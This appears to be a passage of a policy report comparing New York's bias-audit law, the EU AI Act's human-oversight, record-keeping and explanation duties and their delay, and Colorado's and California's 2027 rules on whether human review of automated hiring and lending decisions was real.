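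An auditor can find a gap between groups from a table but can't tell what caused it. For example, a tool might transcribe video interviews and then score the text. If applicants from one group do badly, the transcription may be failing on their accents, or the scoring may penalise how they phrase their answers. The supplier would need to fix different things in each case. An auditor could tell which part was at fault by testing the two separately.

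Still, New York's audits measure gaps between groups, and complete data on the employer's own applicants, at the cut-off it actually uses, would probably improve those measurements more than access to the model's internals would. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, such access did little to improve estimates of the gap between two groups. It becomes valuable when the auditor wants to know why there is a gap.

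Suppliers object that deeper audits would expose their trade secrets. To avoid this, Casper and colleagues suggest that the company keep the model on its own computers and let the auditor connect to it to run any test, including tests of its inner workings. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this approach for future laws. A supplier could still object to particular tests that would let someone reconstruct the model, but this would be a poor reason to refuse all tests.

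The cost objection has some force, because many employers use the same product and it would be wasteful for each to pay for a full technical examination. The supplier could pay for one, while each employer published figures for its own applicants. Those figures cost little to produce, since an employer with decent records can calculate an impact ratio in a spreadsheet. New York City would find it hard to make suppliers based elsewhere pay for an examination, but a state or national government could do so more easily.

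Employers fear being sued if they publish a bad audit result. Wright and colleagues point out that employers have no safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those that publish such a result. A narrow safe harbour might protect an employer for a few months while it corrected the problem. Full immunity would be a mistake because rejected applicants would lose their legal remedy and gain only a published statistic.

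### Certifiers and inspectors

Alternatively, the government could approve the auditors. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI systems. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence in some lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

Such bodies could employ more specialists than a city department, and the state could withdraw its approval from a careless one. The defence would also give developers a reason to seek certification, whereas Local Law 144 gives employers no similar reason to come forward. But if developers could choose among several certifiers and paid them directly, the certifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as New York's auditors. The defence would make leniency more dangerous, because a bad certificate could defeat an injured person's claim. It would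 also have done little for rejected job applicants, who usually suffer neither personal injury nor property damage.

When regulators inspect hiring software directly, the employer does not choose the auditor. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, plans a joint action on automated recruitment for 2027. In such actions, the national authorities that choose to take part examine the same subject in their own countries, through questionnaires or formal investigations, then pool their findings.

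This approach can deal with null compliance, because an authority can question an employer that has published nothing and demand proof that its software plays only a minor role. But authorities can examine only a small share of employers, and the Uber case took six years from complaint to fine. Many European employers also do not record applicants' ethnicity, so inspectors may find it hard to calculate the kind of ratio published in New York.

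With questionnaires alone, the authorities would have to rely on employers' descriptions of themselves. If many employers replied that their software played only a minor role, inspectors could ask a few for their logs and count how often recruiters advanced candidates the software had ranked near the bottom.

New York could make inspection easier by changing what employers must file. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the authority before they use a covered tool, and that the authority publish all audits in one place. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Employers would have much less room to decide that the law does not apply to them. A smaller change would let employers keep making that decision but require them to file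 a one-page statement naming the software and explaining why it is exempt, so that the department would at least have a list of employers to check.

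## The European Union's AI Act

New York City's law binds local employers but not their software suppliers. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies both to developers ("providers" in the Act) that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and to deployers that use them there. It requires that people be able to override and stop the riskiest systems and that authorities be able to examine them. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them until at least December 2027.

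### Which decision systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act either because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the law firm Cooley, the listed uses include employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance and biometrics. Software that scores borrowers or ranks job applicants is therefore normally high-risk.

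The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include share trading, and driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules. Robodebt might also have fallen outside the Act's scope, even though it decided welfare debts. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, but Robodebt's software only applied a rule its programmers wrote, which was to divide a year's pay by 26.

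Even a system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, sets out four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, is not exempt on any of these grounds. A program that checks whether a loan application is complete could qualify, but one that scores the applicant could not.

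The Act exempts a system from the high-risk class if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Under that wording, a developer should not be able to qualify by adding a person who cannot overturn the system's output, because that person does nothing to reduce the output's influence.

The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the draft covers the role of human oversight. The guidelines will not be binding, but Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that national authorities are expected to follow them. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt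 a final version by the end of 2026.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. It lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table gives an example of each for a bank employee who oversees a lending tool.

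| Article 14 requirement | Example at a bank |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the tool is less accurate for self-employed people, and notice if refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score can make a good application look worse than it is |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what default rate a score of 480 represents |
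| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve someone the tool would refuse |
| Intervene in the system, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Take the tool offline and send new applications to staff |

The last two requirements give the overseer what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and the others mostly concern epistemic access. Article 14 does much less about the remaining two conditions they set, self-control and fitting intentions. An exhausted employee, or one who loses a bonus for each override, might have all five abilities and still approve everything.

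The requirement on automation bias is also modest, because knowing about a bias does not reliably prevent it. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI despite a warning.

The requirement for a safe state is useful because stopping a system can itself cause harm. A lending tool that refused every applicant when someone switched it off, for example, would not have stopped safely. After its crash, the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while following a programmed response that was meant to be safe.

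Article 14 does not require a person to review each decision, so a supervisor on the loop may be enough, even where Article 22 of the GDPR requires more. The five abilities also apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer can argue that a simple tool needs less.

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The system's logs must identify the people who checked the match.

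However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in these areas, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit showed. When police use such systems on recorded images, they still may not rely solely on the result to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

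### Who is responsible for oversight

The developer must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The developer's instructions must explain these measures and how to interpret the output, state the system's accuracy, and describe known circumstances in which it could cause harm. A bank that buys a scoring tool should therefore learn more about it than lenders often do now.

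The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

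Article 26 sets no minimum time for a review and leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff when it carries out the developer's oversight measures. If a bank gave one well-trained employee with full authority 2,000 refusals to check in an eight-hour day, the employee would have 14.4 seconds for each, without breaks. An authority could argue that the employee lacks the "necessary support", but the Act does not specify how much support is necessary.

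The word "authority" could have more effect, because it is hard to argue that staff have real authority to override the software's prediction if managers penalise them for departing from it, as naviHealth's managers allegedly did. An investigator would therefore have to look at performance targets as well as job descriptions.

Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Unlike New York's rules, these duties do not depend on how much weight the employer gives the score.

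### Records and access

The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and developers to document how those systems work, so that inspectors have records to examine. The European Commission's *Article 74* contains most of the rules on inspectors' access.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | How an authority gets access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic logs | Developer and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months | By reasoned request to the developer; the deployer has a duty to cooperate |
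| Technical documentation | Developer | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Full access where necessary for the authority's tasks |
| Training, validation and testing data | Developer | None set in the record-keeping article | Full access where necessary, including remotely |
| Source code | Developer | None set in the record-keeping article | By reasoned request, under two further conditions |

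Six months is a short time to keep logs. Earnest's settlement requires it to keep similar records for four years, and the complaint against Uber took about six years to produce a fine. A rejected job applicant who complains after seven months might find that the logs no longer exist. Other laws may require firms to keep logs for longer, and lenders must keep them with the documentation that financial law already requires.

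The Act requires logs to cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It does not expressly require them to record each time a person overrides the output, so whether they must do so is open to argument. An authority would need records of overrides to tell real review from nominal review.

The authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. This order is sensible because data and tests often reveal more about a lending tool than its code does. These limits also partly address the objection to Regulation AT in the United States that officials could get a firm's code too easily. The article does not mention a model's parameters, even though they largely determine the score in a machine-learning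 system.

Officials must keep what they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. The procedure the EU's Court of Justice set out for trade secrets in credit scoring involves weighing the company's interests against one applicant's. Officials' access under the Act does not depend on that weighing.

The public can consult an EU register of high-risk systems. Public authorities must register their use of such a system and may not use one unless its developer has registered it. Private deployers have no such duty, so a borrower may find a lending tool in the register without learning which banks use it.

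Developers must also register systems they consider exempt. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but Parliament and the Council kept it. They did shorten the form, so developers no longer have to summarize why they consider a system exempt. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but journalists and researchers, who are the most likely to look through the register for doubtful claims, can no longer read even a summary.

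Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can also obtain documentation. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, the national authority that enforces the Act, which must provide it without undue delay and obtain it from the firm if necessary. If the documents are not enough to show whether the system discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority to organise tests. IHREC's *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, from Ireland's human rights and equality commission, had called for changes to help such bodies promptly obtain, understand and use this documentation. Going through another authority adds a step, though that authority may have technical staff that an equality body lacks. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question firms directly.

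### Investigating a complaint about a lending tool

Suppose that in 2028 a bank refuses someone a loan because of a low score from a tool it bought, and the applicant complains. The Act's requirements apply fully to the tool. The investigator would normally work for the country's financial supervisor, because Article 74 makes it responsible for AI that banks use in their financial services. A sensible investigation might go like this:

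1. Ask the bank and the developer to preserve the logs, since they may be free to delete them after six months.
2. Look up the tool in the EU register. If the developer has registered it as exempt, request its assessment. The exemption should fail, because the tool profiles borrowers.
3. Ask the bank who oversees the tool, what training and authority they have, how many cases they handle and how often they overturn a refusal. Look at any targets that could discourage them.
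4. Read the technical documentation and instructions, and check whether the bank uses the tool as the developer intended.
5. Obtain the training and testing data and run tests. The investigator could change one fact in the applicant's file at a time, or resubmit old applications and compare the results with the logs.
6. Request the source code if the tests leave a question that only the code can answer, such as why the tool now gives a different score for the same application.

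The investigation might end at the third step if the bank's reviewers have no power to change a refusal. It would take longer if the applicant alleged discrimination, because one file is not enough to show a gap between groups. The authority can order changes or have the tool withdrawn, and most breaches of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. These measures do not give the applicant the loan, for which they would have to use the right to a review under EU consumer credit law.

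### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, the applicant can also demand an explanation from the bank. The bank must explain clearly what role the AI system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

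Article 86 covers decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output, as well as solely automated ones. It would therefore largely close the gap that the Amsterdam appeal court left in the Uber case, where a firm could avoid explaining its software by having a person actually review the decisions.

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the decision, but no right to have anyone reconsider it. It applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. An applicant refused a loan solely because of a score would rely on data protection law, while one refused by an employee who had consulted the score might need Article 86. Most applicants will not know how their refusal was decided, so a bank would do best to give one explanation that satisfies both laws.

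*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. That seems the right standard, but Article 86 does not state it explicitly. A bank could tell an applicant that the score was "an important factor alongside income" and claim to have described the tool's role, but the applicant would still not know which facts had lowered the score.

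### The delay

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act. According to Cooley, industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the pace of implementation. Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the requirements for systems with a listed use by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council attributed the later start date to delays in the technical standards that would show firms how to comply, in setting up the national authorities, and in the arrangements for assessing systems. They concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs that the benefits of an earlier start did not justify.

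Civil society groups opposed the change. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objected in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers had reopened key parts of the Act before those parts had begun to apply, and had presented substantial deregulation as technical simplification. ECNL, which works on civil society law, warned in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the change could set a precedent for weakening other EU digital laws. BEUC thought the proposal risked upsetting a careful balance of interests, and IHREC complained that it lacked an adequate impact assessment.

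The argument about standards has some force, because a developer that designs a product before the standards arrive may have to redesign it afterwards. The argument is less convincing for the simpler duties, since a bank does not need a European standard to let its reviewers overturn a refusal or to keep logs for six months. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed only the technical ones.

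Until December 2027, nobody can enforce Article 14 or Article 26 against a bank or an employer. The duties to keep logs and technical documentation are postponed too. Articles 74, 77 and 86 are in other parts of the Act and keep their original date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74* gives as 2 August 2026. But these articles depend heavily on the category of high-risk systems, and the rules that define that category do not yet apply. A bank could therefore argue that the right to an explanation has no practical effect for now. An authority would also struggle to show that it needs source code to check requirements that do not yet bind anyone. Data protection law still applies.

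The Act will not cover a system that is already on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If a developer lawfully sells the first copy of a lending tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new banks without meeting the requirements, and those banks would not have the Act's oversight duties either. This gives developers a reason to launch early and to put off redesigns, perhaps including improvements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. This deadline prevents a welfare agency from using a non-compliant old system indefinitely, but there is no equivalent for old systems used by banks or employers.

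### The main criticisms

Developers assess most high-risk decision systems themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The developer of a lending or hiring tool assesses the tool and declares that it complies. The developer also decides whether the tool is exempt, a choice similar to the one that let New York employers avoid publishing audits.

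The developer must, however, document its assessment, and an authority can check the evidence behind it. A developer that claims an exemption must also appear in the register, so authorities at least have a list of claims to examine, which New York lacks. Outside assessment would not guarantee independence if developers chose and paid the assessors, as New York's employers do. But a developer that decides its product is not AI or has no listed use registers nothing, so authorities would have to look for such products themselves.

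Critics also object that Article 14 requires effective oversight without defining a measure of it. A system might formally comply because its screen has an override button and its manual mentions automation bias, even if users catch hardly any errors. Defenders reply that no single figure would suit every system, since the same reviewer can improve a poor system's results and worsen a good one's.

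That is a good argument against a universal figure, but not against measurement. Article 9 already requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and to ensure that the systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. An authority could reasonably expect these tests to cover oversight, for example by planting errors and measuring how often trained users catch them. Such a test would still not show how a bank's own staff perform under pressure, and Article 26 does not require the bank to measure this.

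European technical standards were supposed to supply some of this detail. Lawmakers gave the lateness of these and other standards as a reason for the delay. A firm that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has meanwhile published its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. National guides can help firms prepare, but following one does not create the same presumption.

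Authorities may also lack enough staff and expertise. Access to training data is of little use if nobody at the authority can analyse it. Some countries were also late in setting up an authority. The postponement gives authorities more time to recruit. Financial supervisors already have inspectors who know banks well, so enforcement may start more easily in lending than in hiring.

The 2026 amendment also expands the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act. With some exceptions, the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model. It is also responsible for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a firm to preserve data. If a firm resists, the office can impose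 a daily penalty of up to 5% of the firm's average daily turnover. For a company with Uber's 2025 turnover, the maximum would be about €6 million a day, compared with the €4,000 a day a Dutch court imposed on Uber.

The amendment provides for the AI Office to have adequate resources, but its funding depends on the EU's annual budget. The office can also charge firms for the cost of investigating them, but only if it finds a breach. It must pay for routine checks on other firms from its own budget.

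## Colorado and California: proving that human review was real

Companies that use automated decision systems in Colorado or California face new duties from 1 January 2027, eleven months before the EU's postponed duties begin. In both states, the duties depend partly on whether a person really made the decision or only approved the software's output. Colorado also expects the company to support its answer with evidence.

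### What Colorado repealed

Colorado passed its first law on these systems, SB 24-205, in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required companies to take reasonable care, run risk-management programmes and complete impact assessments, which are written studies of a system's purpose, risks and safeguards, whether or not anyone complained. The law that replaced it omits all three duties, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

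Legislators dropped these duties after sustained local and national pressure, both political and legal, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the old law in April 2026. President Trump had also singled it out in Executive Order 14365 as an example of excessive state regulation, according to National Law Review. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

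Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a wider move among states from bias audits to disclosure. Explanations to individuals are a poor substitute for audits, even though New York's audits were easy to avoid and often uninformative. A rejected applicant cannot tell from one explanation whether the software rejects older people twice as often as younger ones. Existing discrimination law still applies in Colorado, and the new law divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. But someone has to suspect discrimination before bringing a claim, whereas the old law would have required companies to look for it.

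### What the replacement requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The technology need not be AI, so a simple calculation like Robodebt's might qualify. The law applies if the output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. To count as a material influence, the output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

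A deployer of such a system must:

- give notice that it uses the system, which it can do with a prominent public notice
- explain an adverse decision within 30 days, including the system's role
- tell the person how to correct inaccurate data, though not opinions, predictions or scores
- offer human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable"
- keep records of its compliance for at least three years, compared with six months for logs under the EU's AI Act

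This law would do little for some people in the earlier cases. It covers work only where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship, which would exclude Uber's drivers if they are contractors, and it exempts fraud prevention. It also mostly exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. It would give much more protection to a student refused a loan by a lender like Earnest.

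### When a score counts as an influence

An employer can nearly always say that a score was one factor among several, and outsiders lack the evidence to check that claim, as in the German and New York cases. SB 26-189 let Colorado's Attorney General address this by writing presumptions, which settle a question one way unless someone proves otherwise.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two definitions of a trivial factor. Under the first, a factor was trivial only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it could be trivial if independent factors played a "significantly larger role". If an employer gave interviews 80% of the weight and an AI score 20%, the score would clearly be more than trivial under the first definition but might be trivial under the second. The Department had chosen the second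 by October, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported that choice.

Both August versions presumed that an output such as a score or ranking had influenced the decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the last condition "penalizes accuracy" because a trained reviewer might reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds.

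The Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes a presumption that covers outputs "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". The quoted wording does not require the outcome to match the output, but the listed evidence that can rebut the presumption includes a decision that departed from the output.

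If the condition has been removed, the Chamber won its argument but the presumption became wider. When the software scores a candidate 90 out of 100 and the manager rejects them anyway, the August wording creates no presumption, but the adopted wording does, and the employer has to point to the manager's departure from the score. For a candidate with a low score, the presumption applies under both wordings.

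The Chamber was right that agreement does not prove influence. But the presumption only determines who must provide evidence, and it is reasonable to put that burden on the employer. By contrast, Uber's drivers at first had to challenge a description of reviews in Krakow that they could not check.

### The hiring manager

Staney describes an example from the adopted rules. A hiring manager interviews the candidates and reviews samples of their work, but also sees how the software scored them. Because the manager saw the score, it is presumed to have influenced the decision. The employer can probably rebut this presumption, but only if the manager "can provide evidence of the review". In a variant, the manager picks whoever the software ranked first and considers no other information, so the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

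People inside the company can easily tell the two managers apart, but an outsider may see only that both hired the top-ranked candidate. A careful manager who kept no notes could therefore end up in much the same position as the careless one. Dated interview notes and marks for the work samples would distinguish the two, especially if the manager recorded them before opening the score.

The example is also simpler than most hiring, because software often removes applicants before any manager sees them. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* describes an employer whose software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Even if a manager interviews those ten carefully, nobody has independently considered the other 77. The interviews might therefore rebut the presumption for the nine interviewed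 applicants who were rejected, but not for the 77.

### What counts as evidence

According to Staney, the adopted rules accept evidence that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had expertise in the subject
- made a decision that was not consistent with the output

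The two lists of rebuttal evidence in the August notice didn't include the time a reviewer spent, and neither did the factors the Chamber wanted the Department to use. Adding it was an improvement. Cigna's doctors had the expertise to judge a claim and presumably the authority to approve it, but nobody can analyse a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Time is also fairly easy to check, since login records may show when a recruiter opened an application and when they rejected it.

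It is also the most expensive item for employers. Staney points out that companies bought these tools so recruiters could screen candidates faster, and that Colorado "now reads that speed as evidence". A recruiter who handles 50 applications an hour has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to confirm that an applicant lacks a required licence, but it is hardly enough to assess a portfolio.

How often a recruiter departs from a tool's output is weaker evidence of real review than it looks. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a careful recruiter who catches half of those errors and never overturns a correct result will depart from it in 2.5% of cases. Over 40 decisions, that averages one departure, with about a 36% chance of none, so a careful recruiter could have the same record as someone who approves everything. Employers could also manufacture departures by occasionally picking the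 second name on the list. Records of what the recruiter read, and for how long, are more informative and harder to fake.

If an employer rebuts the presumption, the law no longer covers that decision, and the employer owes the candidate no explanation under it. Metikoš criticised the Amsterdam court for a similar result in the Uber case. Colorado's rule at least gives employers a reason to conduct and document real reviews. But SB 26-189 does not require them to file that evidence anywhere. An employer can decide for itself that it has a good rebuttal and tell the candidate nothing, and the Attorney General would find out only by asking.

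### Asking for a second decision

Human review also applies after a refusal, when the person asks someone to reconsider. According to Staney, the company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. A request for more information about the system has a 15-day deadline.

A candidate rejected on 4 January 2027 might therefore get an explanation as late as 3 February. If the candidate asked for a review that day, the employer would have until 20 March, 75 days after the rejection. Asking for more information first could add another 15 days. The employer may well have filled the job by then. The August draft required companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but delaying an eviction is more practical than holding a job open.

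The statute sets a fairly demanding standard for the review. The reviewer must:

- be able to approve, modify or override the decision
- have training for the review
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- understand the system's main factors and limits
- not "default to the system output"

Crenshaw told the Department that the statute requires "only" a trained reviewer with authority to override, which leaves out most of this.

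The August draft went further and required, whenever feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It also barred senior managers from steering reviewers and required protection against retaliation. These provisions would address targets like those naviHealth managers allegedly set, which a rule about training or formal authority would miss. The company would have had to record the reviewer's identity, timestamps, the evidence available and a written justification. On this point, Colorado's draft was much more useful to an inspector than the EU's AI Act, which does not expressly require logs of overrides.

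Both the August draft and the adopted rules prohibit AI from assisting in the review. This makes sense because a second score could pull the reviewer towards the same mistake, as the suggested ratings did in the mammogram experiment. The August ban used the statute's defined term for automated decision-making technology, which does not include tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information. A reviewer could therefore still read an AI-written summary of an applicant's file, and might never notice if it left out the fact the applicant was complaining about.

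A company can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable. Under the August draft, it would have to prove with specific evidence that the review was unreasonable, and the relevant factors included the harm, the cost and the company's size. The draft presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. In one of its examples, a landlord refuses to renew a lease after software predicts that the tenant is unlikely to pay rent. The tenant has evidence that an investigation cleared them of some recorded rental violations. The landlord has to consider that evidence, because rerunning the software on the same file would only repeat the mistake.

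In another example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, but does not have to look at the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence. It also resembles the mistake Australia's Ombudsman made over Robodebt, when the office accepted that the software followed its rules without establishing that the rules were lawful.

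### What a developer can keep secret

Under SB 26-189, a developer must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, the categories of training data, known limitations and how to review its outputs. The developer can protect trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds information that the deployer needs to explain a decision.

The August draft added that the developer must cite the legal authority for withholding anything and supply enough information to meet the statute's requirements without revealing the secret. The developer of a tool that scores video interviews could therefore keep the weight of each feature secret, but if it knew that the tool transcribed some accents badly, it would have to disclose that limitation. This division is sensible because employers need to know when the tool fails, and they can learn this without the developer revealing how it works,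 which is what a competitor would mainly want to know.

The deployer may also withhold trade secrets from the person it refused, as long as it tells them it is doing so. But under the August draft, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision. An employer could not use its supplier's refusal to explain the product as an excuse, so it would have a good reason not to buy such a product.

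Neither the statute nor the August draft provides for an outsider to examine a claim of secrecy before the applicant gets a partial answer. The EU's Court of Justice gave that job to a court or data protection authority. In Colorado, the applicant learns that something is missing and depends on the Attorney General to investigate.

### What businesses and privacy groups wanted

At the public hearing on 26 October, technology, banking and other industry groups complained about the tight timetable and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines. The Department had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which, as Crenshaw objected, does not bind future enforcement.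 The law still takes effect on 1 January. The legislature set that date, so the Department may not have had the power to move it.

The Chamber also wanted to limit what people can find out. The October draft treated a person's final score or ranking as personal data that the company must hand over on request. Crenshaw warned that people could use scores to work out how a model operates. One person's score reveals little about a model, but thousands of scores with their inputs could reveal a lot. The concern is therefore stronger for a company that scores many people with a valuable model. Limiting bulk or automated requests would be easier than stopping everyone from seeing their own score.

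Another dispute was over data sources. The October draft required companies to name each source, including data brokers, and presumed that companies knew where their suppliers got information. The Chamber preferred categories such as "public records". A person trying to correct an error needs the source's name to know whom to contact. The presumption about suppliers is harder on a small employer with little bargaining power, though the developer may be able to provide the list of sources.

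Privacy and consumer groups, by contrast, wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in urging them, and one of EPIC's lawyers testified at the hearing. The final rules did become stricter by adding time to the evidence, but that does not establish who persuaded the Department. Business lobbying more plausibly explains the removal of the consistency condition, since the Chamber had asked the Department to strike it less than a month earlier.

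### California's narrower rules

California's new rules come under its consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's.

| | Colorado | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Deployers of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 people or households |
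| Which systems count | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that make a decision without human involvement |
| What the person must do to take a decision outside the rules | Analyse other substantial information, with enough time, authority and expertise | Understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision |
| Before the decision | A notice, which can be public and general | A more detailed notice about the system and the right to opt out |
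| After an adverse decision | An explanation, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable | Access to information about the decision, and a human appeal if the business relies on that instead of an opt-out |

In California, the rules do not apply when a hiring manager interviews every candidate and considers the score alongside other evidence, because the manager is involved in the decision. In Colorado, the same manager's employer has to rebut a presumption. A manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate should fail both states' tests, because California also expects the manager to analyse other relevant information.

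A Californian business can either offer an alternative process to anyone who opts out of automated decisions, or automate every decision and have a person reconsider those that people appeal. Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because few people use one. Patients appealed only about 12% of Medicare Advantage refusals, for example. An opt-out also protects people who would never appeal, but only if they understand the notice before they know whether the software will refuse them.

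According to Zweifel-Keegan, the requirement does not apply to a tool that a business uses solely to assess someone's ability to perform, for a hiring or admission decision, if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exemption gives employers a reason to check that their tools measure what a job needs, which New York's audits do not test. But a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether a tool qualifies.

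California has separate laws for different kinds of decisions. SB 1120 already prohibits health insurers from letting software decide whether to refuse care on medical grounds, and SB 947 will cover workplace discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027.

UK data protection law, which Parliament amended in 2025, uses a similar idea. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how much the decision relied on profiling.

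### Who can enforce Colorado's law

Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 26-189, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. If a company can cure a violation, the Attorney General must normally give it 60 days to do so before taking action. A company that knowingly or repeatedly violates the law loses this protection, and the cure period ends for everyone in 2030. The cure period is less useful to an employer that never documented its reviews, because although the employer can send a missing notice late, it cannot honestly create interview notes for a decision it made a year ago.

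The legislature gave Colorado's Department of Law only $46,190 for enforcement in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience suggests that companies may not take a disclosure law seriously if the authority rarely looks for violations. Colorado's presumption would make each investigation easier, but the state would still have to start one. From January 2028, the Attorney General must report each year how many actions the office has brought and how many cure periods it has offered, so the public will be able to see how much enforcement there is.

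xAI and the Attorney General jointly asked a federal court to halt enforcement of Colorado's old law, and the court agreed on 27 April. Staney reported on 3 December that the halt also delays enforcement of the new law until two weeks after the judge issues a ruling in xAI's case, and that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. Companies' duties still begin on 1 January. National Law Review notes that the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot because it drops the discrimination duties at the centre of the lawsuit.

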